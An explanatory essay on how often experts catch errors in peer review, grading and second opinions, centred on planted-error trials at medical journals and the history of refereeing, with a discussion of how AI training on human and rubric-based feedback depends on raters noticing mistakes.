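# How well experts catch errors in peer review, grading and medical second opinions, and what this suggests for human feedback to AI

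## Expert checking and how AI training came to rely on it

In expert checking, a qualified person looks for errors in someone else's work. Scientific journals, examination boards and hospitals all depend on it, and researchers have studied how well it works in each. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now depend on it too. They pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and others to judge their systems' output, and they use the judgments to train and test those systems. This works as intended only if the people judging the output notice mistakes.

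### Three kinds of checker

When a researcher submits a manuscript to a journal, the editor sends it to a few reviewers, or referees, who work in the same field. Each reviewer writes a report on the manuscript's merits and faults and recommends that the journal accept it, ask for changes or reject it. The editor then decides. Reviewers do not see the laboratory, and often they do not see the underlying data.

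Many graders mark the work of students and examination candidates against a rubric, a written list of criteria and the marks each is worth. Some examination boards ask a second grader to mark the same script.

In a medical second opinion, a clinician reviews a case that a colleague has already assessed. The patient may request it, or the hospital may require it before a major operation. The second clinician may examine the patient in person or only re-read the scan or tissue slide, and may or may not know what the first clinician concluded.

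To score any of these checkers, researchers need a reference standard, an answer they treat as correct. For arithmetic, they can use the answer key. For an essay, other graders' marks may be the only comparison available. A biopsy can settle a diagnosis, but only for patients who have one. Because nobody has a full list of the mistakes in an ordinary manuscript, researchers sometimes insert some on purpose, called planted errors, so that they know in advance what a reviewer should find.

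### Four outcomes and two rates

Take a grader who checks 100 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Twenty of them contain one error each and 80 are sound, but she does not know which are which. Each check ends in one of four ways:

| | Grader reports an error | Grader reports no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions | 12 (error caught) | 8 (error missed) | 20 |
| Sound solutions | 4 (false alarm) | 76 (sound work passed) | 80 |

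The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the checker reports, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Medical papers call it sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker reports as faulty, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate, here 95%.

An expert should count as having caught an error only if they identified it. A grader who rejects a faulty proof because of a step that is actually correct has reached the right verdict without finding the error, and may well be wrong on the next case. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled faulty and correct solutions in medicine, mathematics and other fields for research on the oversight of AI. They observe that earlier work mostly measured whether judges reached the right yes-or-no decision and paid far less attention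 to whether they had found the real problem.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Someone who reports an error in every solution without reading any has a detection rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. Someone who rolls a ten-sided die for each solution and reports an error on six of the ten faces will catch about 60% of the errors, as the careful grader does, but will also wrongly flag about 60% of the sound solutions, far more than the careful grader does. The overall share of correct verdicts is also a poor measure, because the careful grader is right on 88 solutions out of 100, and someone who passed every solution unread would be right on 80.

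How far to trust an error report also depends on how common errors are. If *p* is the share of items that are faulty, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of error reports that are right is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

If 20 of 100 solutions are faulty, 12 of the grader's 16 error reports are right, or 75%. If only 2 are faulty, the same grader would on average catch 1.2 errors and raise 4.9 false alarms. About 20% of her reports would be right, although she catches errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as before.

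Researchers without a reference standard cannot calculate either rate, but they can measure agreement, which is how often, or how closely, checkers give the same judgment. If a colleague with the same two rates marks the same 100 solutions and makes exactly the same mistakes as the first grader, the two agree on all 100 and both are wrong on 12. If his mistakes are independent of hers, they agree on about 83, and each is still wrong on about 12. Agreement is higher in the first case, although the graders are no more accurate and the second catches none of the first's mistakes. An error that most checkers overlook for the same reason is a shared miss, and checkers can agree perfectly while having many shared misses.

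Disagreement is somewhat more informative. When two graders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so 17 disagreements mean at least 17 wrong answers between them, or 8.5 each on average. The true average in the example is 12, and the number of disagreements does not show which grader was wrong. In medicine, similarly, the number of discordant opinions is not the number of diagnostic errors. Discordance is a difference between two opinions on the same case, while a diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is wrong when judged against a reference standard.

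### How training on human feedback works

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. This makes it fluent, but a lot of fluent text is unhelpful or false, so developers train the model further. One established way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number as a reward, and changes to earn higher rewards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits RLHF to Christiano and colleagues, who published it in 2017. According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024), the usual steps resemble those that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 for OpenAI's InstructGPT model.

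Raters are people who score or compare AI outputs. In a comparison, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. The recorded choice is called a preference label. Some developers ask for scores instead. In both cases, the rater only has to recognise a good answer, on the assumption that this is easier than writing one.

Next, the developer trains a reward model, often itself a language model, to predict the raters' choices. Cost is the main reason for this detour. As the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the reward should reflect human preferences, but developers want to ask humans less often. The reward model assigns a number *r* to each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer:

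$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model so that the answers raters chose score higher than the ones they rejected. This usually means minimizing the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the labels.

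In the last step the AI system produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the system towards answers with high scores. Left to itself, this process can carry the system a long way from the text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the system moves away from its starting point:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

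β sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as a three-part system of preferences, reward model and constrained optimisation. The developer can repeat the cycle, with raters comparing answers from the updated system.

The reward model reproduces what raters tend to agree on. The formula has no separate term for a reference standard, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' preferences. If, across many similar pairs, 70% of raters prefer an answer with a hidden mistake to a sound one, a reward model that predicts those preferences accurately will score the mistaken answer about 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is roughly 0.7.

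### Where the feedback comes from now

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For some tasks, a computer can check the output. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the two usual methods: an exact match with a known answer, as in mathematics, and unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare its result with the expected one. Both require someone to know the correct result, and there is no such answer key for a summary of a patient's options or a legal memorandum.

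For tasks of that kind, many developers have borrowed the rubric from grading. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to essay marking, places rubrics between automatic checks, which are too coarse to judge feedback on an essay, and human preferences, which are highly subjective. Each rubric item is a yes-or-no question with a weight, and the reward is commonly the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. If three items have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and an answer satisfies the first and last, its reward is 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

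Experts write some of these rubrics. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Hadas Gold of CNN (2026) describes how this works at Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI developers. The specialists consult others in their field, write a rubric and use it to grade a model's responses, and the model is trained to earn good grades. One of them, an emergency physician who used to teach at Stanford, asks the model questions from her own practice and steps in when an answer is misleading, alarmist or unsafe.

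But expert time is expensive. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a paper on document retrieval in financial services, addresses the problem that specialists cannot give feedback on the scale that reinforcement learning requires. Its method turns a small, fixed amount of their judgment into a reward that the developer can reuse. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) goes further and has language models write the rubrics for medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a substitute for direct expert input. Each rubric has 7 to 20 items, which the models label as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

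An AI grader commonly applies the rubric as well. Developers had already tried AI judgments in the older procedure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reward models trained on a language model's preference labels with ones trained on human labels. With rubrics, the AI grader answers each question and a formula combines the answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this arrangement depends strongly on the quality of the grader. One response is to use several graders at once. *Judging the Judges* (2026) builds the reward from a panel of AI judges and makes the spread between their scores part of the training signal.

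The Chinese developer DeepSeek combines these sources. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rule-based checks and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For harder tasks, the company has replaced the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human labelling, with rubrics and has the model under training act as the grader. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a minimal set of human annotations, but this is the company's assessment of its own method.

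Other developers still describe a substantial role for people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers on data platforms who do "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) discloses that the same model's training data include preference data for reinforcement learning and may include chats on which users have pressed a feedback button. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed further to using experts as teachers, alongside practice in simulated copies of apps.

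The people in these roles vary in expertise. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* cites a Mercor listing offering a psychiatry expert up to $350 an hour to design clinical scenarios and evaluate outputs against evidence-based standards. The work in a listing for generalists, at $50 an hour, includes finding errors in AI search output. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. So "human feedback" may mean a specialist's judgment or a careful reading by someone outside the field.

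Some of this human feedback may also come from AI. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a finding by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. In the other direction, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relays a WIRED report, based on internal documents, that the contractor GlobalLogic seemed to be using human raters to train an automatic rater for Google. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues propose combining human and AI rating openly, either by giving human raters an AI assistant that points out flaws or by letting humans and AI rate separately and relying on whichever is likely to be better in each case.

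Expert judgment therefore reaches AI systems by several routes, some of them indirect. An expert may compare two answers, write the rubric that an AI grader applies, or supply the reference answer from which another model writes the rubric. A mistake can get through on any of them. If whoever writes a rubric does not think of a particular fault, a grader that follows the rubric will not deduct anything for it. How much harm this does is open to dispute, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that this kind of training is robust to erroneous rewards. But if experts overlook many errors, what does an AI system learn from their judgments?

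## Trials that planted errors in manuscripts

Journal peer review is one of the few settings in which researchers have counted the errors that experts miss. Since the 1990s, researchers at several medical journals have sent reviewers manuscripts with planted errors and checked which errors the reviewers caught.

### How such a trial works

Researchers can invent a manuscript, which gives them control over every detail, or add errors to a real paper, which keeps the rest of the text realistic. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, used real papers for a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal in London. They picked three published reports of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. All three concerned medical records or communication, so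 that reviewers from any specialty could follow them. The team removed the authors' names, changed the titles and cut any reference to where the research took place.

The *BMJ* team put 14 errors into the papers and classed nine as major and five as minor. Roughly speaking, only the major errors threaten a study's conclusions. Biased randomisation is a clear example of a major error. If doctors can steer healthier patients towards the new treatment, those patients may do better whether or not the treatment works.

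The reviewers had three weeks for each paper and received the journal's usual guidance. They knew the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them. Two researchers independently read every review, without knowing who had written it, and counted the planted major errors it mentioned. Their counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Judging a review's general quality leaves more room for opinion than counting errors against a list, and pairs of editors who rated the quality of the same reviews agreed less, with a correlation of 0.65.

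These trials count only the planted errors that a reviewer finds, so the reviewer's other criticisms do not affect the count, whether they are right or wrong.

Most of these trials mainly tested whether some change, such as hiding the authors' names or training the reviewers, would improve reviews. The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to groups, treated the groups differently and compared the results. Random assignment makes that comparison fair but does not make the overall detection rate typical of ordinary refereeing. If all the reviewers took less care than usual because the paper was only a test, every group's detection rate could be too low even though the comparison between groups was sound.

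### How many errors reviewers found

Baxt and colleagues tested reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). They wrote a manuscript about a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. Of the reviewers who received the manuscript, 203 (about 78%) returned a review. On average they missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

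Reviewers who found more errors were more likely to recommend rejection. The 15 who wanted to accept the paper had found 17% of the major errors, and the 67 who asked for revisions had found 30%. The 117 who correctly recommended rejection had found 39%, so even they missed most of the major errors.

In the same year Godlee, Gale and Martyn published a trial on whether anonymity affects the quality of reviews. With the authors' permission, they took a paper that a journal had accepted but not yet printed, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received (53%) identified a median of two weaknesses and a maximum of five, according to their summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997). Martyn's *Peer review* (2011) retells the study as a conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, who admits that many reviewers found none of the errors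 and that a few wrote angry letters when they learned of the test.

Some of the reviewers in this trial did not know who had written the paper, and some had to sign their reports. Neither condition significantly changed the number of weaknesses they mentioned, which averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 in each group. But hiding the authors' names did seem to affect the verdict. Godlee and her colleagues report that the odds of a reviewer recommending rejection were about half as high when the names were hidden, although the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.3 to 1.0, so the true effect could be anything from large to negligible.

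The *BMJ* trial was larger, with 607 reviewers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) later examined which errors they had caught. Each paper contained nine major errors, and reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups had received training before the second paper, but it had only a small effect. Reviewers mentioned an average of 0.85 to 1.09 of the five minor errors, depending on the paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a critique of established journals. They may have noticed some of the others and thought them too trivial to report.

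As shares of the errors present, the averages look like this:

| Trial | Reviews | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major | about 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, three papers | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major | 29%, 30% and 33% |
| The same three papers | 418 to 522 per paper | 5 minor | 17% to 22% |

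Individual reviewers differed widely from these averages. For the *BMJ* paper with the lowest average, 2.58 errors, Houghton quotes a standard deviation of 1.9, a measure of how much the individual counts varied. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of spotting each major error, and spotting one had not affected the chance of spotting the next, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. The larger figure means that a reviewer who caught one error was more likely than others to catch another, evidently because some reviewers were more skilled or more careful.

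Some errors were also easier to find than others. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation most often. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones that editors should not expect reviewers to catch. One possible reason is that a reviewer can check the randomisation by reading a few sentences of the methods section, but can find a problem of context only by comparing the paper with information from outside it. Finding the unsupported conclusions that most of Baxt's reviewers missed also required a comparison, between two parts of the same manuscript.

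### The same errors with a different result or in a different language

Two trials suggest that detection rates depend on features of the paper unrelated to the error, as well as on the reviewer and the error itself, which would make the rates harder to interpret.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010), in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half continued with antibiotics for another 24 hours. The researchers chose this question because surgeons were still debating it and either answer would matter equally to patients, according to *Journal bias*, a Science News report from the congress where Seth Leopold presented the team's results. They wrote two versions of the manuscript, a positive one in which one treatment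 did better and a no-difference one in which neither did. The methods sections were identical, and both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places.

The team worked with two orthopaedic journals, which warned their reviewers that they might receive a test manuscript during the year and let them opt out. The manuscript itself came with no such warning. The researchers randomly assigned 238 reviewers to one of the two versions, and 210 returned a review.

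Reviewers of the no-difference version found an average of 0.85 of the five errors (17%), and reviewers of the positive version found 0.41 (8%). Reviewers also gave the methods section a higher score in the positive version (8.24) than in the no-difference version (7.53), although the two sections were identical. About 97% recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the no-difference version. The gap came mainly from one of the journals, *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where the figures were 98% and 71%, according to Science News. At the other, *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, they were 97% and 90%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

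Chance decided which reviewers received which version, so differences in their expertise are unlikely to explain the gap. Reviewers may have read less critically when they liked the result, or those who found the no-difference version dull may have looked for reasons to reject it. A more defensible explanation for part of the gap is that when a trial finds no difference, a careful reader should ask whether it was too small or too crude to detect one, which means re-examining the methods. But faulty methods can also produce a positive result, and *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), lists the lower error count and the higher methods score as forms of bias alongside the recommendations.

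This bias may not change what journals print, because editors make the final decision. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts after submission and found no statistically significant difference in publication rates between those with positive results and those with negative results. Manuscripts with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.88, so the study does not rule out a substantial preference for them. It did not measure how many errors reviewers found, which is the part of Emerson's result most relevant to expert checking.

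An earlier Scandinavian trial, *Multiple Blinded Reviews of the Same Two Manuscripts* (Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson, 1994), had somewhat similar results. It used two fictitious papers, which reviewers read either in English or in their own language (Danish, Swedish or Norwegian). Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that reviewers rated the English version as stronger and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors he had put into it. English may have lent the work prestige, or the reviewers may have found it harder to read critically in a foreign language. The second explanation would account for the missed errors without any bias, but it is a weaker explanation for the higher ratings.

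### Whether reviewers stop at a fatal flaw

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at the University of Oxford, reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s test papers without knowing that it was a test. When Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, cited the experiment years later as evidence that peer review does not work, she replied in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listing three of the flaws, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted fuller comments for the authors, which they never requested. She was sure that many other reviewers would have done the same, since a busy person has little reason to keep listing faults in a paper that can't be fixed.

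If so, the counts measure how many errors reviewers chose to write down, and they could have found more. Schroter and colleagues raised the same possibility about their own trial in 2004: some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn the paper. They argued that this would have affected all three groups equally. That is a good defence of their comparison between trained and untrained reviewers, but the overall detection rate may still understate how many errors reviewers could find.

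The paper in Greenhalgh's letter had eight planted errors, of which no reviewer found more than five, so it appears to be the one that Godlee and her colleagues sent out. If all three flaws she listed were planted, she did better than the median reviewer even though she stopped early. Stopping early also doesn't easily explain why many reviewers found none of the planted errors. They could have stopped at a flaw that the researchers had not planted, but that is less likely because the paper had passed the journal's own review before the researchers altered it.

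A reviewer who stops at a fatal flaw will recommend rejection, so the objection cannot explain low counts among reviewers who recommended something else. At the *BMJ*, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Between 30% and 42% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, which had nine major errors. Schroter and colleagues report that 70% of the reviewers who later completed another review recommended rejecting it, compared with 58% of those who did not complete another.

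In Emerson's trial, stopping early cannot explain why reviewers of the positive version found only 8% of the errors. Nearly all of them recommended publication, so very few can have stopped because they thought the paper was beyond saving. The errors were subtle, so the 8% should not be compared directly with the 29% to 33% at the *BMJ*.

This evidence does not show how many errors the reviewers who rejected a paper could have found. Serious errors are a reason to reject, so reviewers who find more of them will reject more often. Those who rejected would therefore probably have higher counts than the others even if many of them had stopped reviewing halfway through the paper. The reviewers who did not reject are also not a fair sample of all reviewers, because that group leaves out the ones who spotted the worst problems.

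Baxt's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. The 82 reviewers who recommended acceptance or revision found an average of about 27% of the major errors, and the 117 who recommended rejection found 39%. If everyone in the second group had stopped halfway and would otherwise have found twice as many (78%), the average for all the reviewers would rise from 34% to about 57%. This assumption is generous, since some of them surely read to the end, and it still leaves more than 40% of the major errors undetected. Greenhalgh's objection could therefore explain a large part of the shortfall, but not all of it.

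How much the objection matters also depends on what the review is for. A reviewer who stops after three fatal flaws has given an editor nearly all they need to decide whether to publish, but authors who want to repair the paper can't correct errors that nobody mentions to them. In a related complaint, Greenhalgh wrote in a letter that the *BMJ* saw reviewing as a technical search for errors when it should be a matter of interpretation and judgment.

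### What else limits the numbers

Schroter and colleagues point out that reviewers who knew they were in a study might have made less effort, because the paper would never be published, or more effort, because they were being watched. Some reviewers also found the original articles in literature searches. A few assumed that the paper must be good because it had been published, while others realised that someone had tampered with the manuscript and checked it more carefully.

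Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers perform differently when they know they are in a study. One of their five groups received the manuscript in the journal's usual way, with no mention of a study, and another received it under the same conditions but knew about the study. The two groups did not differ significantly. But the 221 reports were spread over five groups, an average of about 44 each, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

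The participants were partly self-selected. At the *BMJ*, 609 of the 1,256 reviewers considered (48%) agreed to join. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued. If reviewers who never joined resemble those who dropped out, the published averages are too high. Dropout also explains most of the rise in the average from 2.58 on the first paper to 2.71 on the second, because the reviewers who stayed had already averaged 2.67 on the first.

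Large numbers of reviewers can also make the results look more precise than they are. More than 400 people read each *BMJ* paper, so the average for each paper is accurate to within about 0.2 errors, but the trial used only three papers, and Godlee's used one. Untrained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found an average of 2.13 major errors in the second paper and 2.71 in the third. Dropout or practice may explain some of that difference, but some of it probably comes from the papers themselves. Adding more reviewers would not show how they would perform on a different set of errors.

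The researchers' choice of errors matters for the same reason. A team that plants obvious mistakes will report a higher detection rate than one that plants subtle mistakes, even if the reviewers are equally good. The number of mistakes may matter too. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not normally send out papers as poor as theirs, which had 14 planted errors each. A reviewer who finds two serious problems on the first page may become suspicious and look for more, but a single error in an otherwise excellent paper gives no such warning. On the other hand, a reviewer who notices many errors may not have space to mention them all.

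Planted errors also have to be visible in the manuscript for the test to be fair, but many real mistakes can't be seen there. If a researcher miscopied numbers from a laboratory notebook or invented some of the patients, the paper may look consistent, and even a reviewer who caught every planted error in these trials could miss the problem.

None of the trials provides a false-alarm rate, so it is impossible to tell from them how often a reviewer who reports a problem is right. The researchers gave credit for finding planted errors and took nothing off for mistaken criticism, so someone who complained about every aspect of the paper would have scored very well. To measure false alarms, they would need to send a sound version of the same manuscript to other reviewers and count how many objected to correct passages. This is difficult because a real paper usually has weaknesses of its own, and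 experts may disagree about what they are. Emerson's two versions cannot be used for this because both contained the planted errors.

All five trials were in medicine, and most used reports of clinical trials. A reviewer who is weak on randomisation may be very good at judging a laboratory experiment or a case report, and checking a mathematical proof is a different task. Houghton adds that the *BMJ* trial included only reviewers in the United Kingdom. Few reviewers had training at the time. In Martyn's dialogue, Socrates is surprised that editors give a difficult job to untrained people and then run a study to show that they are not very good at it.

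The trials are also old. Nylenna's appeared in 1994, and Emerson's reviewers received their manuscripts in 2008 and 2009. Researchers have since planned at least one more experiment, listed on the trials site MedPath, in which orthopaedic reviewers receive a fabricated manuscript with or without the names of prominent authors. It mainly tests whether the names make reviewers more likely to recommend acceptance, rather than how many errors they find.

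## Whether journal refereeing was meant to catch errors

Low detection rates in peer review are weaker evidence that experts are bad at catching errors if journals never asked reviewers to find every error. Historians have studied what journals wanted from referees, which has changed several times since the eighteenth century.

### Protecting the Royal Society's name and money

Henry Oldenburg, secretary of the Royal Society of London, launched the journal *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665. He rarely asked for outside opinions and printed what interested him. *In referees we trust?*, by the historian Melinda Baldwin (2017), rejects the popular account that peer review began with his journal, and traces that account to a 1971 article by two sociologists.

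The Society took control of the journal in 1752, after John Hill, a botanist and actor who had failed to become a fellow, searched old issues for weak papers and mocked them in print. One was a 1703 paper on catching waterfowl by wading in neck-deep with a clay pot over one's head. *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965* (Moxham and Fyfe, 2017) describes how the Society responded by having a committee vote on every paper by secret ballot, without discussion and based on an abstract, so that no individual officer could be blamed for a bad choice.

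People who vote on an abstract can hardly check the paper's argument, and the Society did not claim that they had. From 1752 until 1957, every part of the journal carried a notice that the committee chose papers for their interest or for how the author treated the subject. The Society did not vouch for "the certainty of the facts" or the reasoning, which remained the author's responsibility.

Written reports became routine in 1832, after two fellows had attacked the committee's methods in print. One of them, the physician Augustus Granville, argued that 21 people could not judge papers from every specialty. The Royal Society was not the first to consult referees. The Geological Society's *On the origin of peer review* (2018) mentions evidence of third parties acting as referees from 1818.

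William Whewell, the Cambridge polymath, hoped the Royal Society's referee reports would start scientific discussions, and wanted to publish them. He and the mathematician John Lubbock wrote the first one, on a paper about the motions of the Earth and Venus. They disagreed so strongly that they struggled to draft a report both would sign, according to Baldwin's encyclopedia article *Peer Review* (2020). The Society soon gave up both joint verdicts and publishing the reports, and referees wrote in confidence from then on.

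The Society used these referees mainly for the *Transactions*, which was expensive to print and brought its authors prestige. By the 1850s the journal published only about 30% of the papers submitted to the Society. Favourable reports often praised a paper's scope, originality and significance. When printing costs soared in the 1890s, the Society also asked referees whether authors could cut text or illustrations, and from 1907 it told referees the estimated cost.

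According to the archive catalogue for its *Referees' reports* (1912), the Royal Society used a printed form to ask referees for the *Transactions* whether to publish the paper, whether to publish all or only part of it, whether any modifications were necessary or desirable, and which illustrations to reproduce. None of the questions was about errors, though a referee who found a mistake could mention it under modifications or general remarks.

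### Errors that early referees caught

Nineteenth-century referees nonetheless pointed out logical flaws and errors of fact, and complained when authors gave earlier scholars too little credit, according to *What does peer review do?*, a Cambridge University Press blog post accompanying Moxham and Fyfe's article. They did not always treat such criticism as grounds for rejection. In 1833, for example, a referee found much to criticise in David Brewster's paper on the structure of the eye but left his fellow referee to decide what to report, and the Society published the paper.

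Referees also rejected good work. In 1845 they turned down a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory of gases, which explains how a gas behaves by the motion of its molecules. The paper stayed in the archive until 1892, when the physicist Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, had it published. Rayleigh thought that a learned society naturally hesitates to print anything of uncertain value. A referee whose main concern is the society's reputation has good reason to be cautious, even if that means rejecting some good papers.

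The clearest early example of a referee catching a technical error is from 1936, when Albert Einstein and his assistant Nathan Rosen sent the American journal *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor, John Tate, sent it to a referee. The journal's logbook later helped identify the referee as the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, according to Physics Today's *Einstein versus the Physical Review*. Discover's *Einstein vs. Physical Review* reports that Robertson worked out that Einstein and Rosen had used a bad coordinate system, and that he wrote ten pages about it.

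Einstein replied that he had not authorised Tate to show the manuscript to specialists, called the comments erroneous and took the paper elsewhere. He changed it considerably before it appeared. In a printed note, quoted in a letter to Physics Today, he thanked Robertson for helping to clarify "the original error".

Robertson could find this mistake because the equations were in the manuscript. Being asked to referee the paper may also have given him reason to suspect a problem before he read it, a warning that modern reviewers lack. *Physical Review* did not yet send every paper to referees, and Tate had consulted none before publishing Einstein's famous paper with Rosen and Boris Podolsky, which challenged quantum mechanics. American society journals mostly used referees for papers that already looked questionable, often because the editor wanted help justifying a rejection.

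### How peer review became a mark of legitimacy

Towards the end of the nineteenth century, as the number of journals grew, some scientists began to think that referees should protect the scientific literature as a whole as well as the reputation of a single society. The physiologist Michael Foster complained of "veritable sewage thrown into the pure stream of science". But many leading journals still let their editors decide what to publish, and scientists did not consider those journals less reliable for it. *Nature* made refereeing standard only in 1973.

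Refereeing later grew partly because of editors' workload. By 1953 the US government was spending about 25 times as much on science as before the war, and editors could not keep up with the resulting papers. In the 1950s, members of the editorial board at *Science* complained that refereeing hundreds of technical papers themselves was neither pleasant nor a good use of their time. The journal began to use outside experts.

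Baldwin argues that scientists came to see refereeing as essential to good science because of a political dispute over the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in the United States. Workload does not explain the change. In the mid-1970s several members of Congress accused the NSF of wasting money on frivolous projects, and Representative John Conlan demanded referees' names and the full text of their reports. At hearings in July 1975, nearly all the witnesses defended review by fellow scientists as a crucial part of science. Such review offered a compromise between legislators who wanted accountability for public money and scientists who wanted experts to make the decisions. The term "peer review", which until then had mostly meant grant committees and doctors' assessments of one another, spread to journals in the same decade.

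In Britain, the Royal Society's public position changed too. In 1957, when the old disclaimer disappeared from the *Transactions*, the Society's assistant secretary told librarians that "high-class refereeing" maintained the quality of what learned societies published. The editors of *The Lancet* were still resisting this change in 1989, when they described their reviewers as "advisers not decision makers". In 2011 a House of Commons committee called peer review crucial to the reputation and reliability of research, but found little solid evidence that it worked.

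The idea that referees vouch for a paper's reliability is therefore fairly recent, but it was well established by the 1990s, when researchers began sending referees manuscripts with planted errors.

### What reviewers do and what they can see

An editor may now want a reviewer to do any of four jobs, and the manuscript suits some better than others.

| Job | What the reviewer normally has | What the reviewer normally lacks |
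|---|---|---|
| Judging importance | The manuscript and knowledge of the field | Later research that will build on the result or contradict it |
| Improving the text | The full text, tables and figures | Very little |
| Checking methods | The authors' description of their methods, and summary results | Raw data, analysis code and laboratory records |
| Detecting fraud | The same description and results | Raw data, original images and any independent record of the work |

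Judging importance is partly prediction. *Science* and *Nature* both rejected Kary Mullis's paper on the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that later won him a Nobel Prize. The journal *PLOS One* asks reviewers to ignore importance and judge only the quality of the science. A reviewer there could recommend publishing a sound but dull study that a reviewer elsewhere would reject, even if both agreed about its methods.

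The strongest evidence that peer review helps is about how papers are written. Elton, in *A Defense of Peer Review*, cites a 2008 survey in which 90% of 3,040 scientists agreed that peer review had improved their work, most often the writing and presentation. He also describes a 1994 study at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, in which papers improved on 34 of 35 measures of quality. Some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed limitations and reported statistical uncertainty. The measures mainly concerned communication, statistics and reporting, so a paper could improve on nearly all of them and still rest on a badly designed experiment.

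A reviewer checking a paper's methods depends on what the authors say they did. An attentive reviewer can object to a biased way of assigning patients to treatments if the paper describes it, but only someone with the data or the code can find the programming mistake that turned an average benefit of 2 points into 20. Some journals require authors to share both, but many do not. Michael Eisen, a co-founder of *PLOS One*'s publisher, has said that passing peer review means only that one to four people read the paper and saw no major problems.

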